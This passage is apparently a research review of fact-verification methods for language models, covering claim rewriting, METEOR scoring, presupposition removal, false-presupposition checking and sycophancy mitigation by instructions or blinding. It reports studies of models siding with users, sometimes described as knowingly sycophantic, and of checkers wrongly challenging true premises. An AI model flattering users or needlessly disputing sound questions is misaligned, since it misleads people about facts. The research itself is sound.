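The score can stay high even when the meaning is reversed. Suppose a system wrote "Joe Biden never lived in a large estate bought on a senator's salary". This output matches all 12 words of the reference, in two chunks, and adds only one word. It scores about 0.99 out of 1, although it means the opposite of the reference. An accurate paraphrase that uses different words would score far lower.

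The English winner scored 0.457. *DS@GT at CheckThat! 2025* (Pramov, Ma and Patel, 2025) came second with a method that often reuses claims from the training data. The program finds the most similar training post and, if the similarity is high enough, returns that post's reference claim. Otherwise, it gives GPT-4o-mini the three most similar examples and prompts it to write one. The method came first in seven languages because many test posts were copies or near-copies of training posts.

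Sharma, Suneesh and colleagues (2025), in *TIFIN at CheckThat! 2025*, came third with a fine-tuned 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The model answers who, what, where, when, why and how questions about the post before writing the claim. These questions raised METEOR from 0.29 to 0.34, and showing the model five similar training posts with their claims raised it to 0.41. The second gain may come partly from the same near-copies.

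| English rank | Team | Method | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Pramov and colleagues | Reuse a similar post's claim, or prompt GPT-4o-mini | 0.452 |
| 3 | Sharma and colleagues | Fine-tuned Qwen3, six questions, similar examples | 0.411 |
| 4 | Almada and colleagues | Fine-tuned Flan-T5 Base | 0.406 |
| 9 | Wilder and colleagues | Fine-tuned Flan-T5 Large | 0.374 |
| Baseline | Wilder and colleagues | Copy the first 100 characters of the post | 0.23 |

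Reusing stored claims can make verdicts less sensitive to framing, a benefit that METEOR does not measure. If two people share slightly different versions of a post, both versions can match the same stored claim and so get the same verdict. The danger is that two very similar posts may need different verdicts because they differ by a number or a "not".

Human rewriters can disagree as well. Pramov and colleagues found one post, about Mike Pence's Twitter account, in both the training and the test data with different reference claims. The first claim was only that Pence had changed the banner photo to Biden and Harris, while the second was that he had also unfollowed the president. A verifier could support the first claim and refute the second.

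### The effect on verdicts

Systems in the competition only had to produce the normalized claim, so their scores cannot show whether verdicts improved. Almada and colleagues say the 2023 work by Sundriyal and colleagues significantly improved both retrieval and verdicts, but they give no figures.

*Understanding before verifying* (He, Wu et al., 2026) measured how this rewriting affects verdicts in a related task, checking whether scientific papers represent their sources accurately. The verifier reads a sentence that cites another paper, retrieves passages from that paper, and labels the citation accurate, a minor error or a major error. Before retrieval, GPT-5-mini cuts the sentence to the part that the citation is meant to support, rephrases it to begin with "The study", and joins the remaining assertions with "and".

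The researchers tested 18 classifiers, nine of them smaller models trained for the task and nine general language models. They measured macro F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms for each label, then averages the three labels' scores. Normalization raised it for every classifier, by an average of 0.12 for the smaller models (from 0.44 to 0.56) and 0.10 for the language models. These figures compare each classifier's best set-up with normalization to its best without, on only 144 test citations, and there were more set-ups with normalization to choose from. But the gain was similar in a more controlled comparison, in which a language model selected the evidence. Using the normalized sentence as the query there raised the smaller models' average from 0.44 to 0.55.

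Most of the gain came from better evidence. The language model found 64% of the relevant passages with the normalized sentence and 50% with the original. A conventional keyword search with re-ranking found 45% instead of 38%, but the verdicts hardly changed. Showing the classifier the normalized sentence mattered less, helping the smaller models a little and making no reliable difference for the language models. Five of the 18 classifiers did best with the normalized sentence for retrieval and the original for the verdict.

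A fact verifier could likewise use a neutral version of the claim for the search and the original wording for the verdict. This would preserve words such as "slashed" for the verdict step, but it would also reintroduce the framing. Leite and colleagues found that rhetorical wording harms verdicts even when the evidence is correct. The better choice may depend on whether a particular verifier loses more accuracy from loaded wording or from bad rewrites.

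He and colleagues studied one academic field, where sentences contain little emotive language and no user states a belief. Neither they nor the competition teams measured framing invariance. A direct test would run counterfactual pairs through the rewriter, count how often both versions yield the same claim, and compare the flip rate with and without rewriting. It should also include pairs whose verdicts ought to differ, such as a claim using "slashed" and one using "reduced".

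### What rewriting can lose or add

The worked examples in Wilder and colleagues' prompt show how rewriting can weaken a claim. One post's advice to drink water at certain times to help avoid heart attacks becomes "Drinking water at specific times can have different health benefits". Another post's claim that gargling warm water with salt or vinegar eliminates the coronavirus becomes "Gargling water can protect against coronavirus". Both versions are much easier to support than the original claims. Dropping a qualifier can also strengthen a claim, as when "some patients" becomes "patients".

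Rewriters also add information. Many reference claims in the CheckThat! data describe a photo or video that the system never receives. Pramov and colleagues cite a post that contains a religious verse and asks people to share a video, where the reference claim is that radio in Spain was broadcasting Sanskrit healing verses during the pandemic. A model trained on such pairs may learn to invent details, and its METEOR score rises whenever a guess is right. Wilder and colleagues found that one round of revision often made claims more concise, but further rounds tended to add invented facts.

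Attribution needs more care than it received in the competition. Pramov and colleagues dropped a detailed prompt partly because its outputs often began with "The post claims that", which lowered their METEOR scores. Removing that phrase is harmless because it only refers to the post. But "The minister said that crime doubled" and "Crime doubled" are different claims, and the evidence may support one and refute the other. The verifier used by He and colleagues had to determine whether the cited study had reported something, so they kept the attribution.

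Implications are the hardest to preserve because they often depend on tone. One post in the data praises health workers for being strong enough to carry dead Covid patients with one hand. Its reference claim is that the authorities planted empty body bags in a "fake" pandemic plot. Sharma and colleagues considered the claim unrelated to the post and removed the pair from their training data, along with every other pair that shared too few words. But the post looks sarcastic, and the person who wrote the reference claim probably understood that. If so, filtering by shared words would remove the kind of example that could teach a model to recognise implications.

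A rewriter that spells out implications can also attribute to someone an insinuation they never made. When the meaning is uncertain, it seems safer to check the literal and implied claims separately and show the user both.

### Claims that are literally true but misleading

Rewriting doesn't help with a claim like "Alice has never lost an election" when Alice has only ever run unopposed. The wording is already plain and accurate, but a reader will conclude that she has beaten opponents.

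AVeriTeC's conflicting-evidence label exists partly for such claims, but verifiers often fail to use it even when they read the original wording. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) tested this on 150 AVeriTeC claims with that label. The models received the annotators' evidence, so poor retrieval could not explain their errors. Mistral Small 4 still chose "supported" or "refuted" for 21% of the claims, GPT-5.6 Terra for 29%, Claude Sonnet 5 for 30% and gpt-oss-120b for 48%.

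The original prompt strongly encouraged the conflicting label. It mentioned claims that are literally true but leave out important context, instructed the models not to simply label them "refuted", and gave three examples. When Xu replaced all this with a short definition of each label, the four models labeled 59% to 64% of the claims "supported" or "refuted".

One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but included a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N95 masks for long periods. An earlier panel of three models returned "refuted" with an average confidence of 0.96.

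Even when they wrongly took a side, the models could often identify evidence on both sides. Xu asked them in a fresh context, without mentioning verdicts, whether the evidence contained material support and material refutation. GPT-5.6 Terra identified both for 29 of the 44 claims on which it had wrongly taken a side, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so for 28 of 45. Listing the evidence on each side before choosing a verdict helped three of the four models but also introduced other errors. GPT-5.6 Terra's error rate on conflicting claims fell from 29% to 18%, but the share of claims with one-sided evidence that it labelled conflicting rose from 9% to 20%.

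Xu did not test rewriting, but it seems likely to make this problem worse, because a rewriter that removes a misleading emphasis also removes the reason for using the conflicting label. It is hard to estimate how often this would happen, partly because people disagree about which claims deserve the label. When two reviewers applied the same written rules to 20 claims, one labeled three as conflicting and the other labeled two, with none in common. Xu's error rates therefore depend on AVeriTeC's labels, which no independent reviewers have confirmed.

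### One claim rewritten well and badly

Suppose a user writes, "I'm certain our disgraceful mayor slashed the school budget last year, and the teachers' union says so too." Budget records show a 1% cut, and the union did say the mayor slashed the budget.

| Rewritten claim | Verdict | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| The mayor reduced the school budget. | Supported | Bad: loses the date and the size of the cut |
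| The teachers' union says the mayor slashed the school budget. | Supported | Bad: checks what the union said, not what happened |
| The mayor cut the school budget by 20% last year to cover a deficit. | Refuted | Bad: invents a figure and a reason, so the verdict is right only by luck |
| Did the mayor make a large cut to the school budget last year? | Refuted | Good: removes the insult and the certainty, and keeps the date and the size |

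The union's statement can go to the verifier as a second claim. "Large" has no exact threshold, so the verifier should report the 1% figure along with its verdict.

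## Removing presuppositions from the questions a verifier asks

Many verifiers break a claim into questions before judging it. Neutral rewriting removes presuppositions from the claim, but the model that writes the questions can reintroduce them by stating as fact something the verifier should be checking.

Kim, Pavlick and colleagues (2021), in *Which Linguist Invented the Lightbulb?*, studied this problem in ordinary question answering. When they asked Google their title question, it returned "Thomas Edison", who was not a linguist. They listed the words and constructions that usually carry presuppositions. "Who did Jane talk to?" presupposes that Jane talked to someone, and "Fred's sister" presupposes that Fred has one. Their program extracted such presuppositions by rule and compared each with a Wikipedia page. If the page did not support one, the program reported that the question was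 unanswerable and gave the unverified presupposition as the reason. The only labels were "verifiable" and "not verifiable", so a true presupposition that the page never mentioned got the same label as a false one.

### The 1928 Oscar claim, step by step

Roy Dipta and Ferraro (2025), in *If We May De-Presuppose*, applied the idea to fact verification. Their example is the claim that a Bollywood movie won the Oscar in 1928. The first Oscars ceremony took place in 1929. The method has three steps:

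1. **Split the claim into questions.** A language model writes "Which Bollywood movie has won the Oscar in 1928?"
2. **Remove the presuppositions.** The model rewrites this as three questions. Was there an Oscar in 1928? If there was, has any Bollywood movie won it? If one has, which one?
3. **Reason over questions and evidence together.** A reasoning model receives the claim, the evidence and the new questions, and returns "supported" or "not supported".

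The question in step 1 presupposes that somebody awarded an Oscar in 1928 and that a Bollywood film won it, which is the claim being checked. The instructions for step 1 encourage such questions. One of their worked examples turns a claim about a company's partnership with Amazon Web Services (AWS) into "When did the company partner with AWS?"

For the Bollywood claim, the extra questions probably change the explanation more than the verdict. A verifier that doesn't check whether there was a 1928 Oscar would look for a Bollywood winner, find none, and reject the claim anyway. But a verifier that stops at "there was no Oscar in 1928" would also reject the claim that *Wings* was the 1928 winner. Someone could reasonably make that claim, because *Wings* took the top prize at the 1929 ceremony, which honoured films from 1927 and 1928.

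In step 3 the questions only guide the reasoning. Roy Dipta and Ferraro also tried having a model answer them first and passing the answers on. With OpenAI's o4-mini on 300 biomedical claims, this lowered accuracy under two of three prompts, by 1.2 and 3.2 points, and raised it by 0.3 under the third. They suspect that wrong answers carried through to the verdict.

### How much of the gain comes from the questions alone

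The main tests used BioNLI, with 5,073 biomedical claims, and WiCE, with 358 claims from Wikipedia. Both datasets supply the evidence, so the verifier did not search for it. Roy Dipta and Ferraro tried three instruction prompts. They adapted one from *MiniCheck* (2024), a study of small fact-checking models, and wrote the other two. Their own prompts, SG1 and SG2, differ mainly in the order of their parts. The table gives balanced accuracy for QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model.

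| Dataset and prompt | Reasoner alone | With questions | With presuppositions removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioNLI, SG2 | 73.7% | 76.6% | 76.6% |
| BioNLI, SG1 | 72.3% | 76.7% | 77.7% |
| BioNLI, MiniCheck | 77.6% | 78.0% | 78.3% |
| WiCE, SG2 | 76.4% | 79.3% | 79.0% |
| WiCE, SG1 | 73.4% | 78.2% | 76.4% |
| WiCE, MiniCheck | 80.7% | 81.7% | 82.3% |

Averaged over the six rows, adding questions raises accuracy by 2.7 points, and removing their presuppositions changes it by less than 0.1. On WiCE, removing presuppositions lowers the score by 0.3 points under SG2 and 1.8 under SG1. With o4-mini, the drops under the same two prompts are 0.8 and 0.5. These differences are small for a test of 358 claims and could be due to chance, but they don't fit the paper's statement that removing presuppositions "consistently improves performance across all settings".

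The results on BioNLI are better. Removing presuppositions raised Qwen3-32B's score by 0.8 to 1.3 points over questions alone, and o4-mini's by 1.3 to 3.5. The o4-mini figures come from a sample of 300 claims, so 3.5 points is about ten claims. On FEVER, where claims average eight words, the full method did no better than the reasoner alone and sometimes slightly worse (by up to 0.4 points, with every score around 95%). A claim like "Shakira is Canadian" has little to split up, and many of the claims users enter are about that long.

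Some of the gain came from making the model stricter. Under SG1 on BioNLI, QwQ-32B alone accepted 94% of the supported claims but rejected only 51% of the refuted ones. With the full method, it accepted 87% and rejected 68%. Balanced accuracy rose because the model had been too lenient. The gain was much smaller under the MiniCheck prompt, where the model started out less lenient. Strictness also helps on both datasets because the correct label is "not supported" whenever the evidence doesn't support the whole claim. Roy Dipta and Ferraro counted WiCE's partially supported claims as refuted.

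Other studies give reasons to doubt that splitting up claims reliably helps. *MiniCheck* reports that it made almost no difference to GPT-4's results, at two to four times the cost. In *Think Right, Not More* (2025), sub-questions made verdicts on numerical claims worse, mainly because some led the model away from the central point. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) found a clear gain on one dataset when each part of a claim came with its own evidence. Giving every part the same evidence for the whole claim brought no gain on any of three datasets and a clear loss on one.

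It is also unclear how well step 2 works. Roy Dipta and Ferraro did not check by hand whether the rewritten questions were free of presuppositions, and some questions in one of their published examples still contain them. The claim in that example concerns excess secretion of the hormone ACTH in a disease abbreviated as DM. The rewrite turned five questions into 20, including "Does DM exist?", but the list still contained "What causes the ACTH hypersecretion in DM?" The reasoner skipped many of the questions and wrongly rejected the claim.

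The study's main limitation for framing sensitivity is that it varied the instruction prompt but never reworded a claim or included a stated belief. It therefore didn't test whether the method would help with "Why does the Canadian singer Shakira record songs in Spanish?" The full method narrowed the accuracy gap between the best and worst prompts from 5.2 points to 1.8 on BioNLI and from 7.3 to 5.8 on WiCE. Questions alone narrowed it further, to 1.5 and 3.5. But two prompts can have the same average accuracy and still disagree on many individual claims.

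### True presuppositions that the checker rejects

The presupposition in a question like the one about Shakira comes from the user. The usual remedy is to extract the presuppositions, check each one, and correct the user if any is false. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, tested this and several other methods on four sets of questions, each containing both questions with false presuppositions and questions without them. Methods that caught more false presuppositions generally also challenged more true ones.

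To find the cause, they tested the checking step separately. They gave models presuppositions already known to be true or false and asked for a one-word verdict on each. The table shows how often Gemini 3 Flash was right. Cancer-Myth contains questions written from the perspective of cancer patients and their families. Syn-QA² contains simple questions given false presuppositions by swapping names, such as "Which year did Anne Frank give birth to Johann Wolfgang von Goethe?"

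| Gemini 3 Flash | Cancer-Myth, false | Cancer-Myth, true | Syn-QA², false | Syn-QA², true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search, no reasoning | 93.0% | 32.8% | 92.3% | 74.0% |
| No search, reasoning | 98.0% | 21.6% | 92.3% | 71.7% |
| Web search, no reasoning | 96.0% | 31.0% | 93.7% | 76.3% |
| Web search, reasoning | 98.0% | 20.7% | 93.7% | 76.0% |

Gemini recognised nearly all the false presuppositions but accepted only a fifth to a third of the true medical ones. Web search made little difference. Reasoning made Gemini stricter on the medical questions. It had the same effect on Syn-QA² when Gemini read four retrieved passages, lowering its acceptance of true presuppositions from 67.7% to 53.0%. However, more reasoning does not always lead models to challenge more claims. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026), models that answered queries directly left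 37% to 70% of strongly presupposed false claims unchallenged, even with reasoning switched on.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the checkers label claims false when they cannot confirm them. That is plausible, although a general bias toward answering "false" would produce much the same numbers. The prompt may contribute, since it allowed only "true" or "false", with no option for insufficient evidence.

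A fact verifier could use its "not enough evidence" label here. It would correct the user only when the evidence refutes a presupposition, and otherwise answer the question and mention what it could not confirm. This works only if the verifier can tell "refuted" from "not enough evidence", and the AVeriTeC competition scores suggest that current systems are bad at that.

The Cancer-Myth figures probably make the checker look worse than it is. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), who built the dataset, report that its sound questions are ones that language models had flagged as containing a false presupposition and physicians then cleared, so they are unusually easy to mistake for bad questions. Extracting a presupposition can also change its meaning. In one question, a husband says that an oncologist strongly recommended ending his wife's pregnancy because of her breast cancer. Wang and colleagues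 recorded the presupposition as "terminating the pregnancy is recommended for breast cancer treatment" and counted it as true, but a careful checker could reasonably reject that as a general statement. Syn-QA² avoids both problems, but Gemini still rejected about a quarter of its true presuppositions.

Telling a model to look out for false assumptions has a similar effect. Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, tested this with Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on 240 real questions from Reddit, half of which contained a false presupposition. Without the instruction, neither model explicitly challenged any question. With it, Llama challenged 74% of the false presuppositions but also 57% of the sound questions. Qwen challenged 76% and 78% respectively, so it failed to distinguish between the two. Wagner argues that the instruction "moves the model's threshold, not its knowledge".

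Both of Wagner's models are small, but Zhu and colleagues found the same problem with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They automatically optimised a warning prompt, which raised the share of false presuppositions Gemini corrected to 80%. No model they tested without such a prompt corrected more than 43%. The optimised prompt also led Gemini to find false presuppositions in 41% of the sound questions and cut its scores on other medical tests by about 10% on average.

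### How often real questions contain a false presupposition

Whether this trade-off is worth making depends on how many questions actually contain a false presupposition. Wang and colleagues had a language model grade whole answers from 1 to 5. For a false presupposition, 5 means that the answer corrects it clearly and explains why. For a sound question, 5 means that the model simply answers it. If $V_F$ and $V_T$ are the average scores on the two kinds of question, and $P_F$ is the share with a false presupposition, the expected score is

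$$V = P_F V_F + (1 - P_F) V_T.$$

They set $P_F$ to 0.13. The table applies the formula to the published grades for Gemini 3 Flash on Cancer-Myth, without external evidence.

| Method | False presupposition | Sound question | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 2.19 | 5.00 | 4.63 |
| Prompt optimised on both kinds of question | 3.01 | 4.89 | 4.65 |
| Prompt optimised on false presuppositions only | 4.90 | 2.56 | 2.86 |
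| Decide first whether the question has a false presupposition | 4.70 | 1.21 | 1.66 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that answering directly is best. In this comparison, however, the prompt optimised on both kinds of question does just as well and corrects more false presuppositions, so the trade-off is smaller for some methods than for others. On CREPE, a set of questions from Reddit, the same approach scores lower than direct answering, about 4.6 against 4.9.

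The 13% is a rough estimate based on 100 questions that people asked a chatbot, taken from the public WildChat collection. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 8% to 21%. The annotators disagreed on 15 of the questions, more than the 13 they finally counted as having a false presupposition. They also skipped questions they could not judge without expert knowledge.

Wang and colleagues contrast their 13% rate of false presuppositions with the 21% reported by Kim, Pavlick and colleagues, but the 21% is a share of only the unanswerable questions in a set of Google searches. Unanswerable questions made up 51% of the set, so the rate among all questions is about 11%, close to 13%. In CREPE, the rate is about 25%. False presuppositions are probably more common in questions to a fact verifier than in ordinary chat, because people who consult a verifier have often come across something suspicious.

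The share of questions that contain a false presupposition can reverse the ranking of two verifiers. Suppose verifier A corrects 40% of false presuppositions and never challenges a true one, while verifier B corrects 90% but also challenges 30% of the questions without a false presupposition. In this invented example, a benchmark has 800 questions with a false presupposition and 200 without, while a set of 1,000 ordinary questions has 130 with one and 870 without.

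| Questions handled correctly (invented figures) | Verifier A | Verifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 320 + 200 = 520 | 720 + 140 = 860 |
| Ordinary use | 52 + 870 = 922 | 117 + 609 = 726 |

B does much better than A on the benchmark but much worse in ordinary use, where it challenges 378 questions, 261 of them wrongly. Users would soon learn to ignore its corrections, even when they are right. B outperforms A only when more than 37.5% of questions contain a false presupposition.

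This count weights both kinds of error equally, though they may not be equally harmful. In ordinary use, B corrects 65 more false presuppositions than A but also makes 261 more wrong challenges. B would still be the better choice if missing a false presupposition were more than about four times as harmful as wrongly challenging a true one. That could well be true for a patient who believes that no treatment exists, but it is much less likely for a question about the Oscars.

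## Telling a model to ignore the user's opinion, and hiding it instead

A user's stated belief, such as "I'm certain of it", is usually a separate phrase, so it is easier to remove than a presupposition, which is part of the question's wording. A designer can tell the model to ignore the belief or use blinding, where the model call that produces the verdict never receives the biasing information. Christian and Mazor (2026) compared the two approaches in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, but they tested personal disputes, not factual claims.

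### Sixty disputes with the sides swapped

The experiment used 60 disputes between two parties, over matters such as dirty dishes, overhanging trees, loans and inheritances. For each dispute, two paragraphs told the same facts, one from each party's point of view. The prompt always contained both paragraphs in full, one labelled as the user's side and the other as "their" side, and the model had to answer "You" or "Them". Christian and Mazor then swapped the labels without changing the paragraphs. A model that judged only the content would favour the same party both times. They also tested both paragraph orders and averaged the results.

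They measured the bias in log-odds. If $p$ is the probability that the model sides with party A, the log-odds are $L = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is 0 for an even split and about 4.6 when $p$ is 99%. The bias is

$$L(\text{A is the user}) - L(\text{A is the other party}).$$

The bias averaged 16.10 for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and 9.34 for GPT-4.1, a much stronger commercial one. Both are well behind today's best models. In an otherwise evenly balanced dispute, a bias of 9.34 would raise party A's chance of winning from 1% to 99% when A became the user. Qwen favoured the user in all 60 disputes. GPT-4.1 favoured the user on average but leaned against the user in a minority of disputes.

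These averages can't be converted into a flip rate, because a model that moves from 12 to 3 still favors party A, while a much smaller move from 1 to −1 reverses which party it favors.

Christian and Mazor tried adding three instructions to the prompt:

| Added instruction | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.10 | 9.34 |
| "Do not be sycophantic or biased in my favor…" | above 11 | −5.94 |
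| "Ignore the fact that one of these parties happens to be me" | above 11 | between 2.5 and 6.6 |
| "Answer as if you didn't know which party was me" | above 11 | between 2.5 and 6.6 |

The minus sign means that GPT-4.1 was biased against the user. In a balanced dispute, −5.94 would lower party A's chance of winning from 95% when somebody else was asking to 5% when A was the user. A fact verifier with the same severe over-correction would reject claims because the user believed them. One possible cause is that this instruction, unlike the other two, names a direction to avoid ("in my favor"), but the experiment did not test that.

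### Instructions on factual questions

The disputes have no correct answers, so they cannot show how an instruction affects accuracy. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions*, tested a task much closer to fact verification. They asked three models, acting as a fact-checking assistant, to answer 12,165 yes/no questions from Chinese web searches with "Yes", "No" or "Uncertain", without searching. In some prompts the user added "I think the answer is Yes" (or "No"). Others included both this opinion and an instruction not to accommodate the user's view unless the facts supported it. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

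| Model | No opinion | User wrong | User wrong, instruction | User right | User right, instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Plus | 53.3 | 51.7 | 54.4 | 57.0 | 55.9 |
| Qwen-Plus, reasoning | 61.3 | 56.1 | 63.3 | 71.0 | 64.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 51.5 | 47.4 | 47.3 | 48.1 | 44.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning | 56.7 | 54.8 | 51.6 | 63.9 | 57.2 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite | 44.3 | 42.1 | 37.8 | 52.7 | 42.5 |
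| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite, reasoning | 62.8 | 63.0 | 58.5 | 73.1 | 69.5 |

Telling Qwen-Plus with reasoning to ignore the user's opinion shrank the gap between its accuracy when the user was right and when the user was wrong from 14.9 points to 1.1. With the same instruction, the gap for Doubao with reasoning grew slightly, from 10.1 points to 11.0.

The instruction mostly made DeepSeek and Doubao give fewer definite answers. When the user was wrong, Doubao without reasoning gave fewer wrong answers (12.3%, down from 21.6%), but it also gave fewer correct ones, and its "Uncertain" answers rose from 36.3% to 50.0%. The instruction may not be the only cause, because the prompt that contained it also defined "Uncertain" as covering low confidence, ambiguity and missing information, and the other prompts had no such definition. A fairer comparison would include the definition in every prompt.

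Shapira and colleagues tested two more instructions, which they placed before the user's message. A gentle one asked the model to avoid being overly agreeable and to consider whether the user's claims were correct. A firm one told it to treat the user's claims as hypotheses and not to change its answer merely because of pushback. These are the results for two small open models on general-knowledge questions:

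| | Llama-3.1-8B: none / gentle / firm | Qwen2.5-7B: none / gentle / firm |
|---|---|---|
| Yields to a bare opinion or doubt | 57% / 22% / 43% | 51% / 48% / 44% |
| Yields when the user adds an argument | 90% / 79% / 90% | 72% / 70% / 75% |
| Accuracy on academic questions (MMLU) | 57% / 36% / 55% | 68% / 58% / 52% |
| Accuracy on trivia (TriviaQA) | 62% / 37% / 54% | 40% / 22% / 20% |

The instruction that helped Llama most did almost nothing for Qwen, and neither instruction helped much once the user gave a reason for their opinion. The accuracy losses are alarming because they occurred on questions that included no user opinion. However, the instructions may have disrupted how the models answered particular kinds of question rather than reduced their knowledge, since Llama's accuracy on a harder version of the academic test hardly changed under either instruction.

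Dubois and colleagues found that instructing a model to answer "without being sycophantic" helped less than rewriting did. Bhalla and Gligorić found that a plain instruction sometimes increased sycophancy.

Shapira and colleagues think instructions are imprecise because sycophancy is one case of in-context updating, the general process by which a model revises its answer in response to information in its prompt. Their two instructions mentioned only the user, but the drop in deference to credible sources described earlier was closely correlated with the drop in deference to the user (0.87 for the four frontier models).

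The researchers also looked for a cause inside the two small models. Using only examples of sycophancy, they selected 1,000 of each model's billions of weights and set them to zero. Llama then yielded to users less often (38% instead of 57%), but both models also accepted fewer valid corrections from reliable sources. When the researchers repeated the selection using only claims from reliable sources, about a third of the weights were the same, whereas a control selection based on trivia questions shared only about 1%. So these models seem to use some of the same weights to process a user's opinion and a credible report, and an instruction to resist one could easily weaken the response to both.

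The behavioural tests limited models to single-letter replies, which may exaggerate the trade-off. According to *Room to Reconsider* (2026), sycophancy and self-correction fall together when a model cannot finish its reasoning, but not when it has room to reason.

### Asking a copy that cannot see the opinion

Christian and Mazor's alternative was to send the dispute to the same model in a fresh call, without the earlier conversation. They replaced "my side" and "their side" with randomly lettered labels such as "Person D's side" and "Person Q's side". The new call doesn't identify which party is the user, so the model cannot favour the user.

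In the experiment, however, the original model, which had information about the user's identity, gave the final answer after receiving the copy's. Qwen adopted the copy's answer in 85% of cases and GPT-4.1 in 79%. The remaining bias was much smaller than with instructions alone, but still statistically significant under all three instructions.

Both models deferred more often when the copy had sided with the user. The rates were 94% against 89% for Qwen and 83% against 76% for GPT-4.1, and the difference was significant in four of the six combinations of model and instruction. (Qwen's two rates cannot average to 85%, and the paper does not explain the mismatch.)

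The researchers wrote the blinded prompts themselves because the models were poor at it. When the models could choose whether to consult a copy of themselves, Qwen almost never did so for a dispute. GPT-4.1 did roughly 20% to 70% of the time, depending on the instruction, and the calls often left out information the copy needed.

### Whether the bias is knowing

Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes "knowingly sycophantic", since they had received an unbiased answer and still sided with the user. A model that has its blinded answer doesn't have to guess what that answer would have been, so bad guessing cannot explain the remaining bias.

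But the deferral rates don't require any knowledge of being biased. Suppose a model just adds up two influences in log-odds, a pull $w$ toward the copy's answer and a push $u$ toward the user. It then defers with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w+u)}} \text{ if the copy favours the user, and } \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w-u)}} \text{ if not.}$$

With $w = 1.37$ and $u = 0.22$, these come to 83% and 76%, GPT-4.1's rates, so a slight, unexamined lean toward the user is enough to produce them.

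GPT-4.1 also overrode the copy in 17% of the cases where the copy had favoured the user. Sycophancy cannot explain those rulings, which went against the user. Overrides in the user's favour were seven points more frequent, and only that difference needs an explanation that involves the user.

The private-grader test by Shapira and colleagues also suggests that sycophancy is not a deliberate attempt to please. Their models were just as sycophantic in private, although they understood who would see the answer and could act on that knowledge in a separate task with points at stake. A deliberate attempt to please should have weakened. The test doesn't settle the matter for GPT-4.1, because it used a different task and different models, and a habit instilled by training could persist without an audience. Asking for explanations of the overrides might have helped, but Christian and Mazor allowed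 only one-word answers.

### Redacting within the same conversation

A simpler method would be to have the model rewrite the prompt without the biasing information and then answer the rewritten prompt in the same conversation. Christian and Mazor tested this in a separate experiment on race and gender. They used 65 yes/no decisions about a person, such as whether to approve a loan. Each decision had several versions that stated the person's race and gender and one that stated neither.

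The user first showed the model the full scenario and asked for a redacted version. The researchers inserted a correct redaction as the model's reply, so a bad redaction could not affect the result. The user then asked the model to imagine that it had never seen the original and to answer only the redacted version. The table shows how far the answers were, on average, from those of a model that had seen only the redacted version.

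| Condition | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| What if you hadn't known? | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Redaction in the same conversation | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Redaction removed the systematic bias, in that race and gender no longer predicted the answers. But it left the answers further from the blinded ones than they were with no instruction. GPT-4.1 became more likely to say yes and Qwen less likely. Passing answers from a fresh call back to the original model brought the distance from the blinded answers below the "no instruction" level for both models.

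Some of the distance probably comes from the extra turns and odd wording rather than from any memory of race and gender. Running the same conversation on scenarios that never mentioned either would show how much. Either way, a fact verifier could treat all its users alike and still reject too many claims.

Weston and Sukhbaatar (2023) found a similar pattern on factual questions in an earlier experiment, reported in *System 2 Attention (is something you might need too)*. They had Llama-2-70B extract everything but the user's opinion from a message and then answer from the extract. One user asked which American actor performs with the band Dogstar and suggested Johnny Depp. The model agreed when given the full message but correctly answered Keanu Reeves when given only the extract.

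| Input for the final answer | Correct |
|---|---|
| Original message, with an opinion | 62.8% |
| Original message, with an instruction to be unbiased | 71.7% |
| Original message and extract | 74.5% |
| Extract only | 80.3% |
| Question with no opinion | 82.0% |

When the user suggested a wrong answer, telling the model to ignore the user's opinion left accuracy at only 38%. The test used only 200 prompts and the model is very old, so the six-point gap between keeping and discarding the original prompt is suggestive at best.

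A fresh context helps only if it leaves out something harmful. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) reported that models find more errors in a document when they review it in a new session. In a later analysis, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) reported that reviewing in a new session scored 28.6% on a combined measure of errors found and false alarms, compared with 27.1% for reviewing in the same session, which is not a significant difference.

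### Blinding a fact verifier

The "no opinion" column in Liu and colleagues' results shows roughly how well hiding the user's opinion would work on their questions, since a model that never receives the opinion answers as if nobody had given one. When the user was wrong, DeepSeek and Doubao scored about 4 to 7 points higher with no opinion than when told to ignore it, while Qwen-Plus scored 1 or 2 points lower. Hiding the opinion also gives right and wrong users the same verdict, which none of the instructions did. However, it removes a useful hint when the user is right. Doubao with reasoning scored 73.1% with a correct opinion and 62.8% with none.

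To apply blinding, the program would extract the claim and send only that to a fresh model call, which writes the search queries, reads the evidence and returns the verdict. The search must be blinded too, because a wrong belief can distort the queries, as it did for GPT-5.6 Luna in Xiao and Yu's experiment. A model that sees the user's message can write the reply, but the program should not let it change the verdict, since GPT-4.1 overrode its blinded copy about a fifth of the time.

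Hiding the user's opinion requires removing not only phrases like "I'm certain" but also earlier turns of the conversation, including the model's own answers, and any stored profile of the user. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain and Park, 2025) found that profiles built from two weeks of real conversations increased excessive agreement by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attributing the opinion to someone else would reduce its influence but not eliminate it. In *BASIL*, a third party's belief still moved models' estimates, though much less than the user's did.

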